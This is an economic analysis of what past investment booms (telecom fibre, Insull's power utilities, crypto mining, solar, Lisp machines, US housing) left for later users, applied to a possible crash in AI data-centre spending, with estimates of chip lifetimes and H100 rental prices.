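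Global Crossing changed less. Its customers stayed connected while a court cut its debts. ST Telemedia of Singapore then took control, and creditors got the other 38.5 per cent of the shares. Sources disagree about the size of the loss. Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* estimates from the company's filings that the network cost nearly $4 billion, while InternetNews' *FCC Approves Global Crossing Deal* repeats the company's figure of more than $15 billion. ST Telemedia's purchase valued all the shares at about $407 million, but the network was worth more than that because the company still had some debt.

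Indian companies bought two of the other undersea networks. Reliance paid $211 million for FLAG Telecom, and VSNL, part of the Tata group, bought Tyco's 60,000 kilometres of cable. Rediff's *VSNL completes Tyco acquisition* (2005) says the purchase would give VSNL more bandwidth for businesses such as software and outsourced office work.

There is little evidence that the glut created India's outsourcing industry, which was already large when VSNL completed its purchase of Tyco's undersea network in July 2005. Lower prices may have helped earlier, but VSNL and Reliance were arguing in 2004 about who controlled the capacity into and out of India, so Indian customers may not have received the full benefit. The purchase was also not certain to be profitable, even at a low price. In Le Maistre's *VSNL Buys Tyco's Subsea Network*, a TeleGeography analyst warns that undersea cables are expensive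 to maintain and that capacity was selling for very little.

### Who wanted dark fibre?

The best-known buyer was Google. In early 2005 it advertised for people to negotiate dark-fibre contracts for "a global backbone network", meaning long-distance links between its sites. The journalist Om Malik told WNYC Studios that Google was building a parallel internet and might offer free wi-fi in shopping districts. Google itself said in Data Center Knowledge's *Google* (2006) that it needed the fibre to connect its data centres to one another and to AT&T's network.

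A company without its own long-distance network pays another company to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, a service called transit. Google could carry its traffic to places where other networks met and hand it over directly. This is called peering, and often neither side pays for it.

By 2009 Wired was claiming that YouTube, which Google had bought in 2006, paid nothing for bandwidth. Streaming Media Blog's *YouTube's Bandwidth Bill Is NOT Zero* (2009) objected that low transit costs didn't make bandwidth free. CircleID (2009) pointed out that Google had to pay to run its private network. The original builders' losses had lowered the price of fibre, but the equipment, buildings and staff still cost money.

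Google was already rich when it bought this fibre. Smaller companies mostly benefited from the price war by renting capacity at low market prices, without having to buy a bankrupt company's cable. US LEC, a telephone company in North Carolina, leased cheap lines to enter new markets and moved customers to its own network once it had enough of them.

### Did cheap bandwidth make YouTube possible?

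YouTube is the best case for the popular account, because video uses a lot of data and the company had little money. *Video Internet* (Norton, 2007) reports that YouTube was buying 20 gigabits per second of transit by February 2006. In Norton's model of a small video service, transit makes up more than three-quarters of monthly costs.

In 2002 transit cost about $150 a month for each megabit per second. At that price YouTube's 2006 traffic would have cost $3 million a month, and the $11.5 million it had raised would have lasted less than four months. At 2006 wholesale prices of around $10 to $20, the same traffic would have cost $200,000 to $400,000 a month. YouTube probably paid more than wholesale, since Writers Write's *Burn Rate and YouTube's Mega Bandwidth Bill* (2006) cites a Forbes estimate that its bandwidth costs were approaching $1 million a month. A customer that size would also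 have got a discount in 2002, so the real saving was smaller than these prices suggest, but it was still large for a company that had only just begun to sell advertising.

YouTube needed several other things, which its founders and first big investor describe in Sequoia Capital's *YouTube ft. Steve Chen*. Homes were getting broadband, ordinary cameras could record video, and a program called Flash could play video in any format in a browser. Early cloud companies offered cheap hosting, which probably depended on cheap bandwidth. Without broadband or Flash, free long-distance fibre would have helped little.

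The link to Netflix is looser. In 2002 Odlyzko did not think internet costs threatened the video-rental chain Blockbuster, and he expected people to download films and play them later. Netflix, which then sent DVDs by post, began streaming in 2007. IEEE ComSoc reports that much of the surplus fibre lay unused for more than a decade, until streaming and other services took up a good deal of it in the early 2010s. That fibre saved companies from digging new trenches when streaming became popular. But fibre that was still unused in 2010 can't have carried the services that started in 2005, though companies' knowledge that it was there may have kept prices down.

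Cloud computing needs fast links between data centres, and Google's purchases are direct evidence that surplus fibre supplied some of these links. The purchases don't show that cloud services would have come much later if companies had needed to pay full price for new cables. Kshirsagar lists cloud computing among the gains from fibre but doesn't estimate how much of it depended on the surplus.

### Why didn't the glut reach people's homes?

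Long-distance capacity was only a small part of the cost of connecting a household. Around 2003 the average broadband customer used so little data that Odlyzko put the long-distance cost at about $2 a month, out of a typical bill of $50. Free long-distance transmission would have cut that bill by only 4 per cent.

The rest of the money went mainly on local lines, equipment and service. Laying fibre to a house cost roughly $1,500, and each line served one customer, so companies had much less reason to build competing lines along every street than between New York and Chicago. A consultant told Gerena that high-speed access could cost 10 to 20 times as much in rural areas as in cities.

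Even where broadband was on sale, most people didn't buy it at first. The number of US broadband lines still rose quickly through the crash, from 2.8 million at the end of 1999 to 12.8 million two years later and an estimated 27 million at the end of 2003. Telephone and cable companies supplied most of these by upgrading wires they already had. The boom's surplus of long-distance fibre did little to speed up this growth.

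Video made long-distance prices matter much more. Norton's example is a 210-megabyte, hour-long television programme, which averages about 0.47 megabits per second. At 2002 transit prices, each person watching at the busiest time would have added about $70 a month to the sender's bill. At 2006 prices, it would have been $5 to $9. Cheap long-distance capacity therefore became valuable once millions of homes had connections good enough for video, several years after the glut began.

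One bankruptcy did lead cable companies to improve their networks. They had relied on @Home to connect their customers to the internet, and when it failed in 2001 they had 30 days to build a replacement. They then found that exchanging traffic directly with one another and with large websites saved each of them money, at least $1 million a year by Norton's estimate. They might have made the change anyway, but the crash forced them to do it at once.

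### What if companies had built more slowly?

If companies had laid no new long-distance fibre after 1997 but had still bought better equipment for the strands they had, capacity could have grown a hundredfold by the end of 2001, while demand grew only fourfold. Even if the network had been full in 1997, it would then have had 25 times the capacity it needed. If traffic had doubled every year from then on, it would have filled the network around the middle of 2006.

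This estimate is rough, because some older fibre couldn't take the newest equipment and some routes would have filled up before others. But it suggests that YouTube could have started on the fibre in place in 1997, and that companies would then have had several years' warning to lay more for streaming. Steady investment would probably have provided enough fibre in time.

Without the boom, prices might not have fallen so low. In 1996 the long-distance market was as concentrated as one with four companies of equal size, and the companies in it could have kept much of the saving from better equipment. The boom brought in enough rivals that the saving reached customers. Hogendorn found that most of this added competition came from leases, which suggests the same benefit could have cost less, since companies could have shared trenches without digging so many new ones.

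The improvement in equipment may also have depended on the boom. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) attributes a surge in both telecom research and construction to rapid traffic growth and the belief that it was even faster. If slower investment had meant less research, each strand of fibre would have carried less traffic and capacity would have cost more. This argument is closer to Morck's argument about research than to the popular account of cheap leftover cable, and it may be the better defence of the bubble.

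The crash did little harm to the internet's long-distance capacity, because a longer boom would only have added cables to a surplus that already took years to use. But the crash also cut off money for local networks, which were still scarce, because investors who had lost money on long-distance fibre became reluctant to fund any kind of telecom company. Gerena describes a company called Teligent, which wanted to connect buildings by radio instead of laying local wires. It lost its funding before it finished its network, and it spent 16 months in bankruptcy.

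### What happened to research and productivity?

Telecom customers hardly changed their spending. US telecom revenue fell by only 2.7 per cent in 2002, from $302 billion to $294 billion. Equipment makers suffered far more because they depended on new construction, and a network with spare capacity needs little new equipment. Announcements of new undersea cables almost stopped. Laser Focus World reports that technologies for getting more capacity from each fibre, which companies had promoted heavily during the boom, found few buyers.

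Nortel of Canada, one of the largest makers of optical equipment, cut more than half of its workforce within about two years and went bankrupt in 2009. Lucent, which had inherited the research centre Bell Labs from AT&T, also shrank drastically and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Both cut research heavily. The crash removed much of their market, but accounting scandals and new competitors also contributed to their decline.

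US telecom investment roughly halved between 2000 and 2003, and it was still below its peak more than a decade later. Some of that fall was healthy, because the peak included a lot of unnecessary building, but it is harder to see the lost research that way. Cheap fibre encouraged engineers to invent services that used more data, while leaving them less reason to improve how data was carried.

US productivity growth seems at first to support the optimistic view. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995 and about 2.5 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000. It grew by more than 3 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004, during and after the crash, and then by roughly 1.5 per cent a year over the following decade.

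Stephen Oliner, Daniel Sichel and Kevin Stiroh concluded in 2007 that information technology was central to the faster growth of the late 1990s. Computer makers were becoming much more efficient, and other businesses were buying a lot of computers. Technology still contributed after 2000, but less. They thought companies had also raised productivity by restructuring and cutting costs when profits fell, and they didn't expect those gains to last. The crash may therefore have raised productivity for a few years independently of cheap fibre.

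John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, later found that the slowdown began before the financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. He took this as a sign that an unusual burst of gains from computers and the internet had ended.

The timing doesn't fit the idea that surplus fibre drove productivity growth. Productivity grew fastest when most of the fibre was unused, and growth had slowed by the time video began to fill the cables. But official figures leave out some of the value of free services such as YouTube, so people may have gained more than the statistics show.

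## Which other booms left something useful, and which did not?

People who write about bubbles choose railways and fibre as precedents partly because both are still in use. Kshirsagar finds that in railways, electricity and telecoms, investors lost money but society kept the benefits. Three cases are too few to show that most booms leave something useful, especially since these were not picked at random. Even if only 37 per cent of all booms did, there would be a 5 per cent chance that three picked at random all had.

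To learn what booms leave behind, we need to look at some that left very little. Goldfarb and Kirsch make a similar point about racehorses in *Bubbles and Crashes*. If most Triple Crown winners ate more oats than vegetables, a trainer learns nothing from this unless the losing horses ate differently. Goldfarb and Kirsch wanted to know what causes bubbles, so they collected 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, including ones that speculators had ignored.

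Technologies that spread without a mania would also be useful comparisons. The telephone may be one. In 1879 Alexander Graham Bell's company struggled to get $50 for shares with a face value of $100. A settlement with its main rival then sent the price to $600 within months, but the company had only 338 shareholders, and outsiders could hardly buy telephone shares before 1881. Goldfarb and Kirsch can't tell whether this was a bubble, but it didn't involve the general public, and the network grew anyway. However, Bell's patents protected the company from competition, so it could wait for profits more easily than a railway with a competitor nearby.

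### Did Insull's power stations drive the innovation of the 1930s?

Samuel Insull ran a group of electricity companies with about 12 per cent of US generating capacity. *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005) describes the group as a pyramid. The companies at the bottom generated and sold electricity. Above them were several layers of holding companies, whose main assets were shares in the companies below. In 1928 and 1929 Insull added two more layers because he feared that the financier Cyrus Eaton would take control. In 1930 he bought Eaton out for $56 million, much of it borrowed against the top companies' shares.

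Manufacturers' revenue fell by 63 per cent in the Depression, while electric utilities' revenue fell by only 6 per cent. Even that small fall could ruin a holding company. Suppose an operating company takes in $100 million, spends $60 million on running its plants and pays $30 million to its own lenders and preference shareholders. The remaining $10 million goes to a holding company that owes $5 million in interest. If revenue falls by 6 per cent and costs stay the same, the holding company gets only $4 million and defaults, although the operating company can still pay everyone it owes.

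Insull's empire collapsed in 1932, after falling share prices left him with no more security to offer his lenders. It had 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders, and Kshirsagar puts their losses at more than $2 billion. Almost all of these came from the holding companies and investment trusts. Insull's three big Chicago operating companies were still earning nearly as much as before, according to Time's *Shaken Empire (Cont'd)*. The largest casualty was Middle West Utilities, a holding company whose subsidiaries served 5,321 towns and villages. Time's *After Insull* reports that it lost some subsidiaries to creditors and carried on as a smaller company.

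The plants lasted much longer than the companies that had owned them. The State Line power station, on the Illinois-Indiana border, opened in 1929 to supply Chicago. Its first generator was the largest in the world until 1954, according to ASME's *State Line Generating Unit 1*. A local history, *The State Line Generating Station*, records that it closed in March 2012, when new pollution rules would have made it too expensive to run. *Northwest Indiana Data Center Attracting Business*, from Inside INdiana Business, reports that a $40 million data centre has since opened on the site.

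Electricity supports the claim that useful assets can survive a financial collapse, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse makes them cheap. Most of the operating companies kept their own debts and charged regulated prices, so no buyer of a bankrupt power station started a price war like the one in transatlantic cable.

The economist Alexander Field has shown that the decade after the crash was unusually innovative. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, measures multifactor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. These are his growth rates, in per cent per year:

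| Period | Private non-farm economy | Electric utilities | Railways | Telephones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–29 | 2.02 | 2.51 | 1.63 | 1.60 |
| 1929–41 | 2.31 | 5.55 | 2.91 | 2.01 |
| 1941–48 | 1.29 | 5.87 | 2.56 | 0.53 |

Field's choice of 1941 as the end year affects the result. John Kendrick, who compiled most of the data, compared 1929 with 1937 and found slower growth than in the 1920s. But 14 per cent of workers were still unemployed in 1937, so many businesses were producing far less than they could. Unemployment was 9.9 per cent in 1941, before the country was fully at war. Field's choice seems reasonable, though it gives the 1930s only a small lead over the 1920s. At his rate of 2.31 per cent a year, productivity rises by 32 per cent in twelve years, compared with 27 per cent at the 1920s rate of 2.02 per cent. He now puts growth in the 1930s higher, at almost 3 per cent a year.

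*The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) gives three main reasons for the growth: factories finished switching to electric power, companies did more research, and governments built roads, bridges, dams and airports. Research jobs in manufacturing rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 27,777 in 1940. Streets and highways were worth 6.5 per cent as much as private fixed capital in 1929 and 10.7 per cent as much in 1941.

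Only the switch to electric power depended much on what the utilities had already built. Factories had run their machines from overhead shafts and belts. Once each machine had its own motor, a factory could spread out on one floor and arrange the machines to suit the work. But Field says most of the switch happened in the 1920s, before Insull's investors lost their money, so it didn't depend on those losses.

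Field also credits luck. Advances in chemicals, aviation and electrical machinery happened to arrive together, and he thinks they had little to do with the Depression. Railways were an exception, because they couldn't raise money for new equipment and so looked for better ways to organise what they had. This was a benefit of the crash, but it came from a shortage of money, not from cheap assets.

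The productivity figure for electric utilities may include some benefit from overbuilding. Productivity grew 5.55 per cent a year and almost doubled in twelve years. If power stations built in the 1920s had spare capacity, selling more electricity from them would have raised productivity without any new technology. Better generators would also have raised it, and we can't tell from the growth rate alone how much each contributed.

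A company's research can continue through a collapse in its share price, as it did at the radio company RCA. RCA's shares fell 97 per cent, from $568 in September 1929 to $15 in 1932, and didn't recover until the 1960s, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. Yet Field lists RCA among the companies whose research contributed most to productivity, and which were profitable again well before the war.

### What did cryptocurrency mining leave for AI?

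The cryptocurrency boom has supplied AI companies directly. Miners use computers to compete at solving puzzles, and the winner receives new coins. Bitcoin miners use chips that can do only one kind of calculation, so their machines are almost useless for anything else. Miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, mostly used graphics chips, which can also train and run AI models.

Ethereum's price fell by more than three-quarters between November 2021 and June 2022. On 15 September 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the network switched to a method that needs no mining, and all of its miners' machines lost their purpose that day. Miners had been making about 900 trillion attempts per second at the network's puzzle, and a typical graphics card could make 60 to 100 million. That implies about 9 to 15 million cards, or somewhat fewer because some miners used specialised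 machines.

The cards were still a poor match for large language models, because most were made for video games. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A common gaming card had 10 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would have taken 35 cards, with very slow connections between them. Five of the best data-centre chips could hold it. Gaming cards were more useful for small models such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator that could run on one card, but many went to gamers.

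The founders of the neocloud CoreWeave began mining Ethereum in 2017. In the slump of 2018–19, they bought graphics cards cheaply from struggling miners and began renting out computing power. CoreWeave later bought far more powerful chips new, at full price. The used cards gave the company experience and its first customers, but they make up little of what it rents out today.

Bitcoin mining sites have proved much more valuable than the machines in them. A large mine has land, a substation and permission to draw a great deal of electricity, and a new data centre may wait years for these. In late 2023 Ben Gagnon, then chief mining officer of the Canadian company Bitfarms, decided that its power supplies were worth more than its mining machines. The company is now becoming Keel Infrastructure, as Tully (2026) describes in *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*. Many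 of its competitors have made similar deals.

| Date | Mining company | AI customer or buyer | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Core Scientific | CoreWeave | About 200 megawatts for 12 years, worth about $3.5 billion |
| November 2025 | IREN | Microsoft | About 200 megawatts for five years, worth $9.7 billion including chips |
| June 2026 | Genesis Digital Assets | AiOnX | $500 million for a major stake, with plans to convert the mines |
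| July 2026 | TeraWulf | Anthropic | 20-year lease in Kentucky, worth $19 billion |

*A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (Amir, 2026) reports the AiOnX purchase, and *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (Skibell, 2026) reports TeraWulf's Kentucky lease. The lease shows a mining company changing its business, but not necessarily converting a Bitcoin mine into a data centre.

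Core Scientific comes closest to the story about bankrupt owners. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, emerged in January 2024 with less debt, and signed its first contracts with CoreWeave five months later. But it kept its sites, so CoreWeave had to pay the going rate to use them.

That rate was much higher than companies could earn from mining. The first contracts are worth about $1.5 million a year for each megawatt, and CoreWeave also pays for the electricity. At mid-2024 prices, a megawatt of efficient Bitcoin machines earned very roughly $0.9 million a year and used about $0.4 million of electricity, leaving $0.5 million for the machines and all other costs. Mining companies would have had a good reason to switch even if cryptocurrency had never crashed.

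The mining boom therefore helped AI companies get power sooner, but the power wasn't cheap. Mining companies' shareholders kept much of the gain because demand for power connections already far exceeded supply.

### Did solar overcapacity leave factories or knowledge?

Solar panel makers expanded quickly in the late 2000s, especially in China, where local governments and state banks helped pay for the factories. German subsidies provided much of the demand. By 2011 the industry could make far more panels than people were buying. Panel prices fell from about $4 per watt of capacity in 2008 to about 80 cents in 2012, and many producers failed. Q-Cells of Germany filed for insolvency in April 2012. The main subsidiary of Suntech, which had recently been the world's largest panel maker, followed in March 2013.

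Some of the fall came from the end of a shortage of purified silicon, the main raw material. Silicon cost more than $400 a kilogram at its peak in 2008 and about $30 by the end of 2011.

Panel prices evidently stayed low because manufacturers had learned to make panels for much less. If panels had been cheap only because factories were selling at a loss during a temporary glut, prices should have risen once demand caught up. Instead, yearly installations more than tripled between 2011 and 2017, and prices halved again.

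Few of the original production lines could have provided this benefit for long, because manufacturers replaced their main cell design at least twice over the following decade or so. The knowledge lasted longer, including how to make thinner silicon wafers, cut them with less waste and produce more efficient cells. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of MIT found in 2018 that public and private research lowered costs the most between 1980 and 2012, but that larger factories became almost as important after 2001. Some of the gain therefore depended on having big plants, even if no particular plant lasted.

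Overbuilding can speed up this kind of learning. The cost of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number made has doubled, so cost is proportional to *Q*^(−0.32), where *Q* is that total. The industry in the first section's example builds 10 units a year under steady investment or 30 a year in a boom. After three years the totals are 30 and 90, so costs are 30 per cent lower in the boom. If the boom then crashes and building stops, steady investment reaches a total of 60 after six years, and the boom's cost advantage shrinks to 12 per cent. If the boom had continued, it would have produced 180 units by then and lowered costs by another fifth.

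On these assumptions, the boom helps and the crash hurts. The calculation may overstate both effects, because research lowers costs even without extra production.

The glut also ended some experiments. The American company Solyndra made tube-shaped panels that needed no purified silicon, a design that looked sensible when silicon was expensive. It went bankrupt in September 2011, after receiving a federal loan guarantee of $535 million. Its panels might have failed anyway, but cheap silicon removed their main advantage and made it much harder for other unconventional designs to compete.

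### Which booms left little?

The AI industry had an earlier hardware bust. In the early 1980s companies became excited about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying a large set of rules. Programmers usually wrote them in Lisp, and several firms built computers specially for that language. Phillips (1999) calls the episode an AI "bubble" in *If It Works, It's Not AI*.

Lisp machines solved a real problem. The PDP-10, a common research computer, used 18-bit addresses, so a program could reach only 262,144 (2^18) memory locations. A big expert system needed far more. Lisp programs also took up a lot of memory on the PDP-10. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, describes a short program that took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on an early Lisp machine built at MIT.

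General-purpose computers soon caught up with Lisp machines because they sold in much larger numbers, so their makers could afford to improve them faster. Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, had product revenue of $101.6 million in 1986 but only $55.6 million in 1988, and it went bankrupt a few years later. Graylin and colleagues also blame confused goals and a habit of designing everything in-house. Cuts in military funding hurt sales too.

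Buying a bankrupt firm's Lisp machines made little sense, because a new general-purpose computer could do the same work and much else. The skills of the staff at Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, held their value better. While its machine sales collapsed, its revenue from services such as training and consulting rose from $12.6 million to $25.5 million. When AI revived in the 2010s, researchers used different methods and ran them on graphics chips. Decades of sales to video game players had paid for most of the development of those chips.

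The American housing boom before 2008 left houses that last for decades and stay usable after a bankruptcy. Investment firms bought tens of thousands of repossessed homes at low prices and rented them out, which fits the theory that new owners buy a bubble's assets cheaply and put them to use. But a cheap house mostly benefits the people who live in it. It gives engineers and new businesses little that they couldn't get before, and many of the surplus houses were in places with few jobs.

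The bust also cancelled out the extra building. Before the boom, American builders typically started about 1.5 million homes a year. They started 7.7 million from 2003 to 2006, 1.7 million more than usual, but only 3.5 million from 2009 to 2013, 4 million fewer than usual. Demand was weak after the financial crisis, so the country didn't need all of those missing homes at once. Still, the boom and crash together left it with fewer homes than steady building would have, and many cities later had a shortage.

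### How do the cases compare?

Splitting up the cryptocurrency boom gives seven kinds of asset to set against the five conditions.

| Asset | Lasts long? | Cheap to run? | Many uses? | Open to outsiders? | Demand grew in time? | What later users gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insull's power stations | Yes | No, they burned coal | Yes | Yes, at regulated prices | Yes | Reliable power, but no obvious discount |
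| Ethereum miners' graphics cards | A few years | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cheap computing for small models |
| Bitcoin machines | A few years | No | No | Yes | Not outside mining | Almost nothing |
| Mining sites and power connections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only at full price | Yes | Power several years sooner |
| Solar factories | No | No | No | Yes, through panel sales | Yes | Cheap panels and better methods |
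| Lisp machines | No | No | Few | Yes | No | Some ideas and skilled people |
| Houses built before 2008 | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes | Slowly | Cheaper homes, little innovation |

The solar factories fail three of the conditions, yet they arguably did more for later technology than anything else in the table. The conditions describe when somebody can reuse an old asset, so they don't apply to knowledge, which other companies can copy after the asset is gone. Housing meets most of the conditions but did little for innovation. A surplus helps innovation only if it is in something that inventors or growing businesses were short of.

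These judgements are rough. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so seven assets from five booms can't show which conditions matter most. It is also easy to decide that an asset had "many uses" once you know that somebody used it. A fairer test would take the construction booms in Gildea's much larger sample and have people score each asset using only what investors knew at the time. Researchers could then check whether the assets with high scores were the ones that later businesses used.

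## What would be left of the AI build-out after a crash?

An AI data centre combines types of assets that fared very differently in earlier booms. Its chips resemble Ethereum miners' graphics cards, which stayed useful for a few years, while its power connection could outlast several generations of chips. How much a crash would leave for later users depends first on how much builders spend on each.

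### Where does the money go?

Builders measure AI data centres by the power they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of this, $30 billion goes on computing hardware and $14 billion on land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment.

Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* reaches almost the same total from different inputs. If each of Nvidia's Rubin chips draws 3,000 watts, a gigawatt can run about 333,000 of them. At $80,500 apiece, including a share of the server, they cost $26.8 billion. The data centre costs another $15 billion. New power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt, or $3 billion for the 1.2 gigawatts the site needs for chips and cooling.

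Other estimates differ more. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the research firm Bernstein put the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt, 42 per cent of it for physical infrastructure, while Nvidia had put it at $50–60 billion.

The table below starts from Epoch AI's totals and adds Goldman's $3 billion for power. The finer breakdown and the asset lifetimes are rough assumptions, although Microsoft's Amy Hood has also given a lifetime of 15 to 20 years for the company's data-centre space and power.

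| Part | Cost per gigawatt | Share | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $25 billion | 53% | Disputed |
| Networking | $5 billion | 11% | 6 years |
| Cooling | $3 billion | 6% | 15 years |
| Electrical equipment on site | $6 billion | 13% | 20 years |
| Buildings and land | $5 billion | 11% | 30 years |
| New power supply | $3 billion | 6% | 30 years |

Servers make up a larger share of yearly costs than of the initial cost, because owners have to replace them sooner. On these figures, with a six-year chip life and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers account for a little over 60 per cent of the yearly cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a similar figure of 60 per cent, which covers running costs as well as construction.

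Suppose each part loses its usefulness evenly over its life. This is how much of the original $47 billion would remain:

| Chip life | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 37% | 30% | 12% |
| 6 years | 63% | 39% | 12% |
| 8 years | 70% | 50% | 12% |

A more generous method is to count each part as fully useful until its owner retires it. If chips last six years, everything is still running after five years, but if they last three, only 47 per cent is. After 15 years, 30 per cent is still running in both cases, or about 38 per cent on Bernstein's split.

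These ages run from installation, so most of the equipment would be young if a crash came soon. If spending has been growing by 80 per cent a year, 44 per cent of everything companies have bought is less than a year old, and 69 per cent is less than two years old. Even chips that last only three years would have some use left.

The share of spending that goes on long-lived assets will probably shrink as the boom continues. Goldman Sachs projects that computing hardware will rise from 65 per cent of spending in 2026 to 69 per cent in 2031, because companies will put more of their new chips into buildings they already have. It assumes that existing sites will provide 15 per cent of the space needed in 2026 and 30 per cent in 2031, which suggests that companies can reuse data centres without anyone going bankrupt.

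### How long do AI chips last?

In its accounts, a company spreads the cost of chips over their expected useful life. If it buys $12 billion of chips, it reports a cost of $2 billion a year if it assumes they will last six years, or $4 billion a year if it assumes three. The choice affects reported profits but not what the chips can do.

According to Stratechery, most hyperscalers depreciate their servers over about five years, and even that may be too long. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly, while Meta raised its own to five and a half. That November, the investor Michael Burry complained that such long lives made no sense for chips that Nvidia replaces every two or three years.

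Kshirsagar, a technology policy researcher at Princeton, gives an even lower figure of one to three years, which he attributes to physical wear and the arrival of better chips.

Wear alone probably doesn't justify that figure. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training roughly 200 times in 54 days, equivalent to about 8 per cent of the chips each year. At that rate, if every fault destroyed a chip, 78 per cent would still work after three years and 61 per cent after six. Engineers can fix some faults, so the real losses may be smaller, although older chips could fail more often than Meta's new ones.

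Customers also keep renting old chips. Nvidia released the V100 graphics processing unit (GPU) in 2017, the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that in November 2026 cloud companies were still advertising the V100 at a median of 99 cents an hour and the A100 at $1.94. An advertisement doesn't prove that anybody is paying, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes customers renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, sometimes until 2028. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also arranges some chip rentals, so it knows the market well but has an interest in it.

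Owners can resell used chips too. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that a resale market for these two chips opened in July. But lenders may not rely on resale prices. Nvidia is supporting the future value of ageing chips, which SiliconANGLE calls a telling sign, and lenders would have little need for that support if they trusted the resale market.

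Kshirsagar's stronger argument is about competition. He doubts that a newcomer with three-year-old chips could keep up with companies running the latest ones, and he expects two-year-old H100s to be "comparatively worthless" in a crash in 2027. He is probably right that old chips wouldn't be enough to build the most advanced models. But many customers want less advanced models, and SemiAnalysis thinks H100s can still be the best value for some training work. An economic life of five or six years for chips looks reasonable for now, but all this evidence comes from a period when chips were scarce, which is a serious limitation.

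### What has happened to rental prices?

SemiAnalysis publishes two measures of the H100's hourly rental price. The composite is an average of prices that the firm collects every hour from cloud companies and marketplaces, with extra weight on the hyperscalers. The composite also includes some contract prices from surveys, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The one-year contract range covers the middle half of the prices reported in a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

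| Period | Composite | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| Late 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Spring 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

The middle of the contract range fell from $2.80 in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose almost 40 per cent, to $2.35, in five months. The composite did not show this rise, probably because cloud companies seldom change their posted prices and instead run out of chips when demand is high. By February they had no H100s left to rent without a contract. The contract price is the better guide, since most customers rent for six months or longer.

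Later figures come from other indexes and don't continue these series. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares a mid-October index of actual neocloud deals, at $2.74 an hour, with a median advertised price of $3.53. Sarı's median for November was $3.92. It excludes negotiated contracts and uses one typical price per provider, so a small firm counts as much as Microsoft.

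Sarı also groups the A100 with other chips from 2020 to 2023. The group's median rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, while the median for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some of this reflects changes in which companies and models were on the list, but the A100 and the other chips in its group didn't lose most of their value in those two years.

SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage mainly to AI agents, which use far more computing than chatbots, and to image and video generation. Supply also fell short of plans. Memory prices had risen four- or fivefold in a year, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or abandoned new data centres, which made the old chips more valuable.

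### Is there a surplus yet?

In September 2026, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that the supply of chips for rent had "gone to zero". Two months later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden glut. In early December, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers' accounts of start-ups that had committed to more servers than they could use. Parekh reported that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, from $15.50 to about $11.

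Most rents had not yet fallen. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) gives two measures of the hourly rent for a B200, a Blackwell chip. Over the three months to early December, one rose from $6.38 to $8.92 and the other from $5.52 to $6.62. Even SpaceX's reduced rent was higher than both. New American rules had stopped Chinese customers from using some chips remotely. One neocloud's chief executive guessed that this might return a gigawatt of computing to the market, but he didn't expect a glut. Goldman's figures imply that companies were buying about 18 gigawatts of chips in 2026, so a gigawatt is less than three weeks of purchases.

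There was therefore no general surplus of chips in early December, though a few companies had more than they needed. But these prices are a very poor guide to what chips would cost after a crash. When every chip is in use, customers bid against each other, and the price can rise until some of them drop out. If a crash left some chips idle, their owners would undercut each other to attract customers.

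Suppose an industry has 100 chips and customers want 110 at the current price. If demand falls 18 per cent, to 90, ten chips have no customer. That could set off a price war like the one Hadley described, and the price could fall by much more than 18 per cent.

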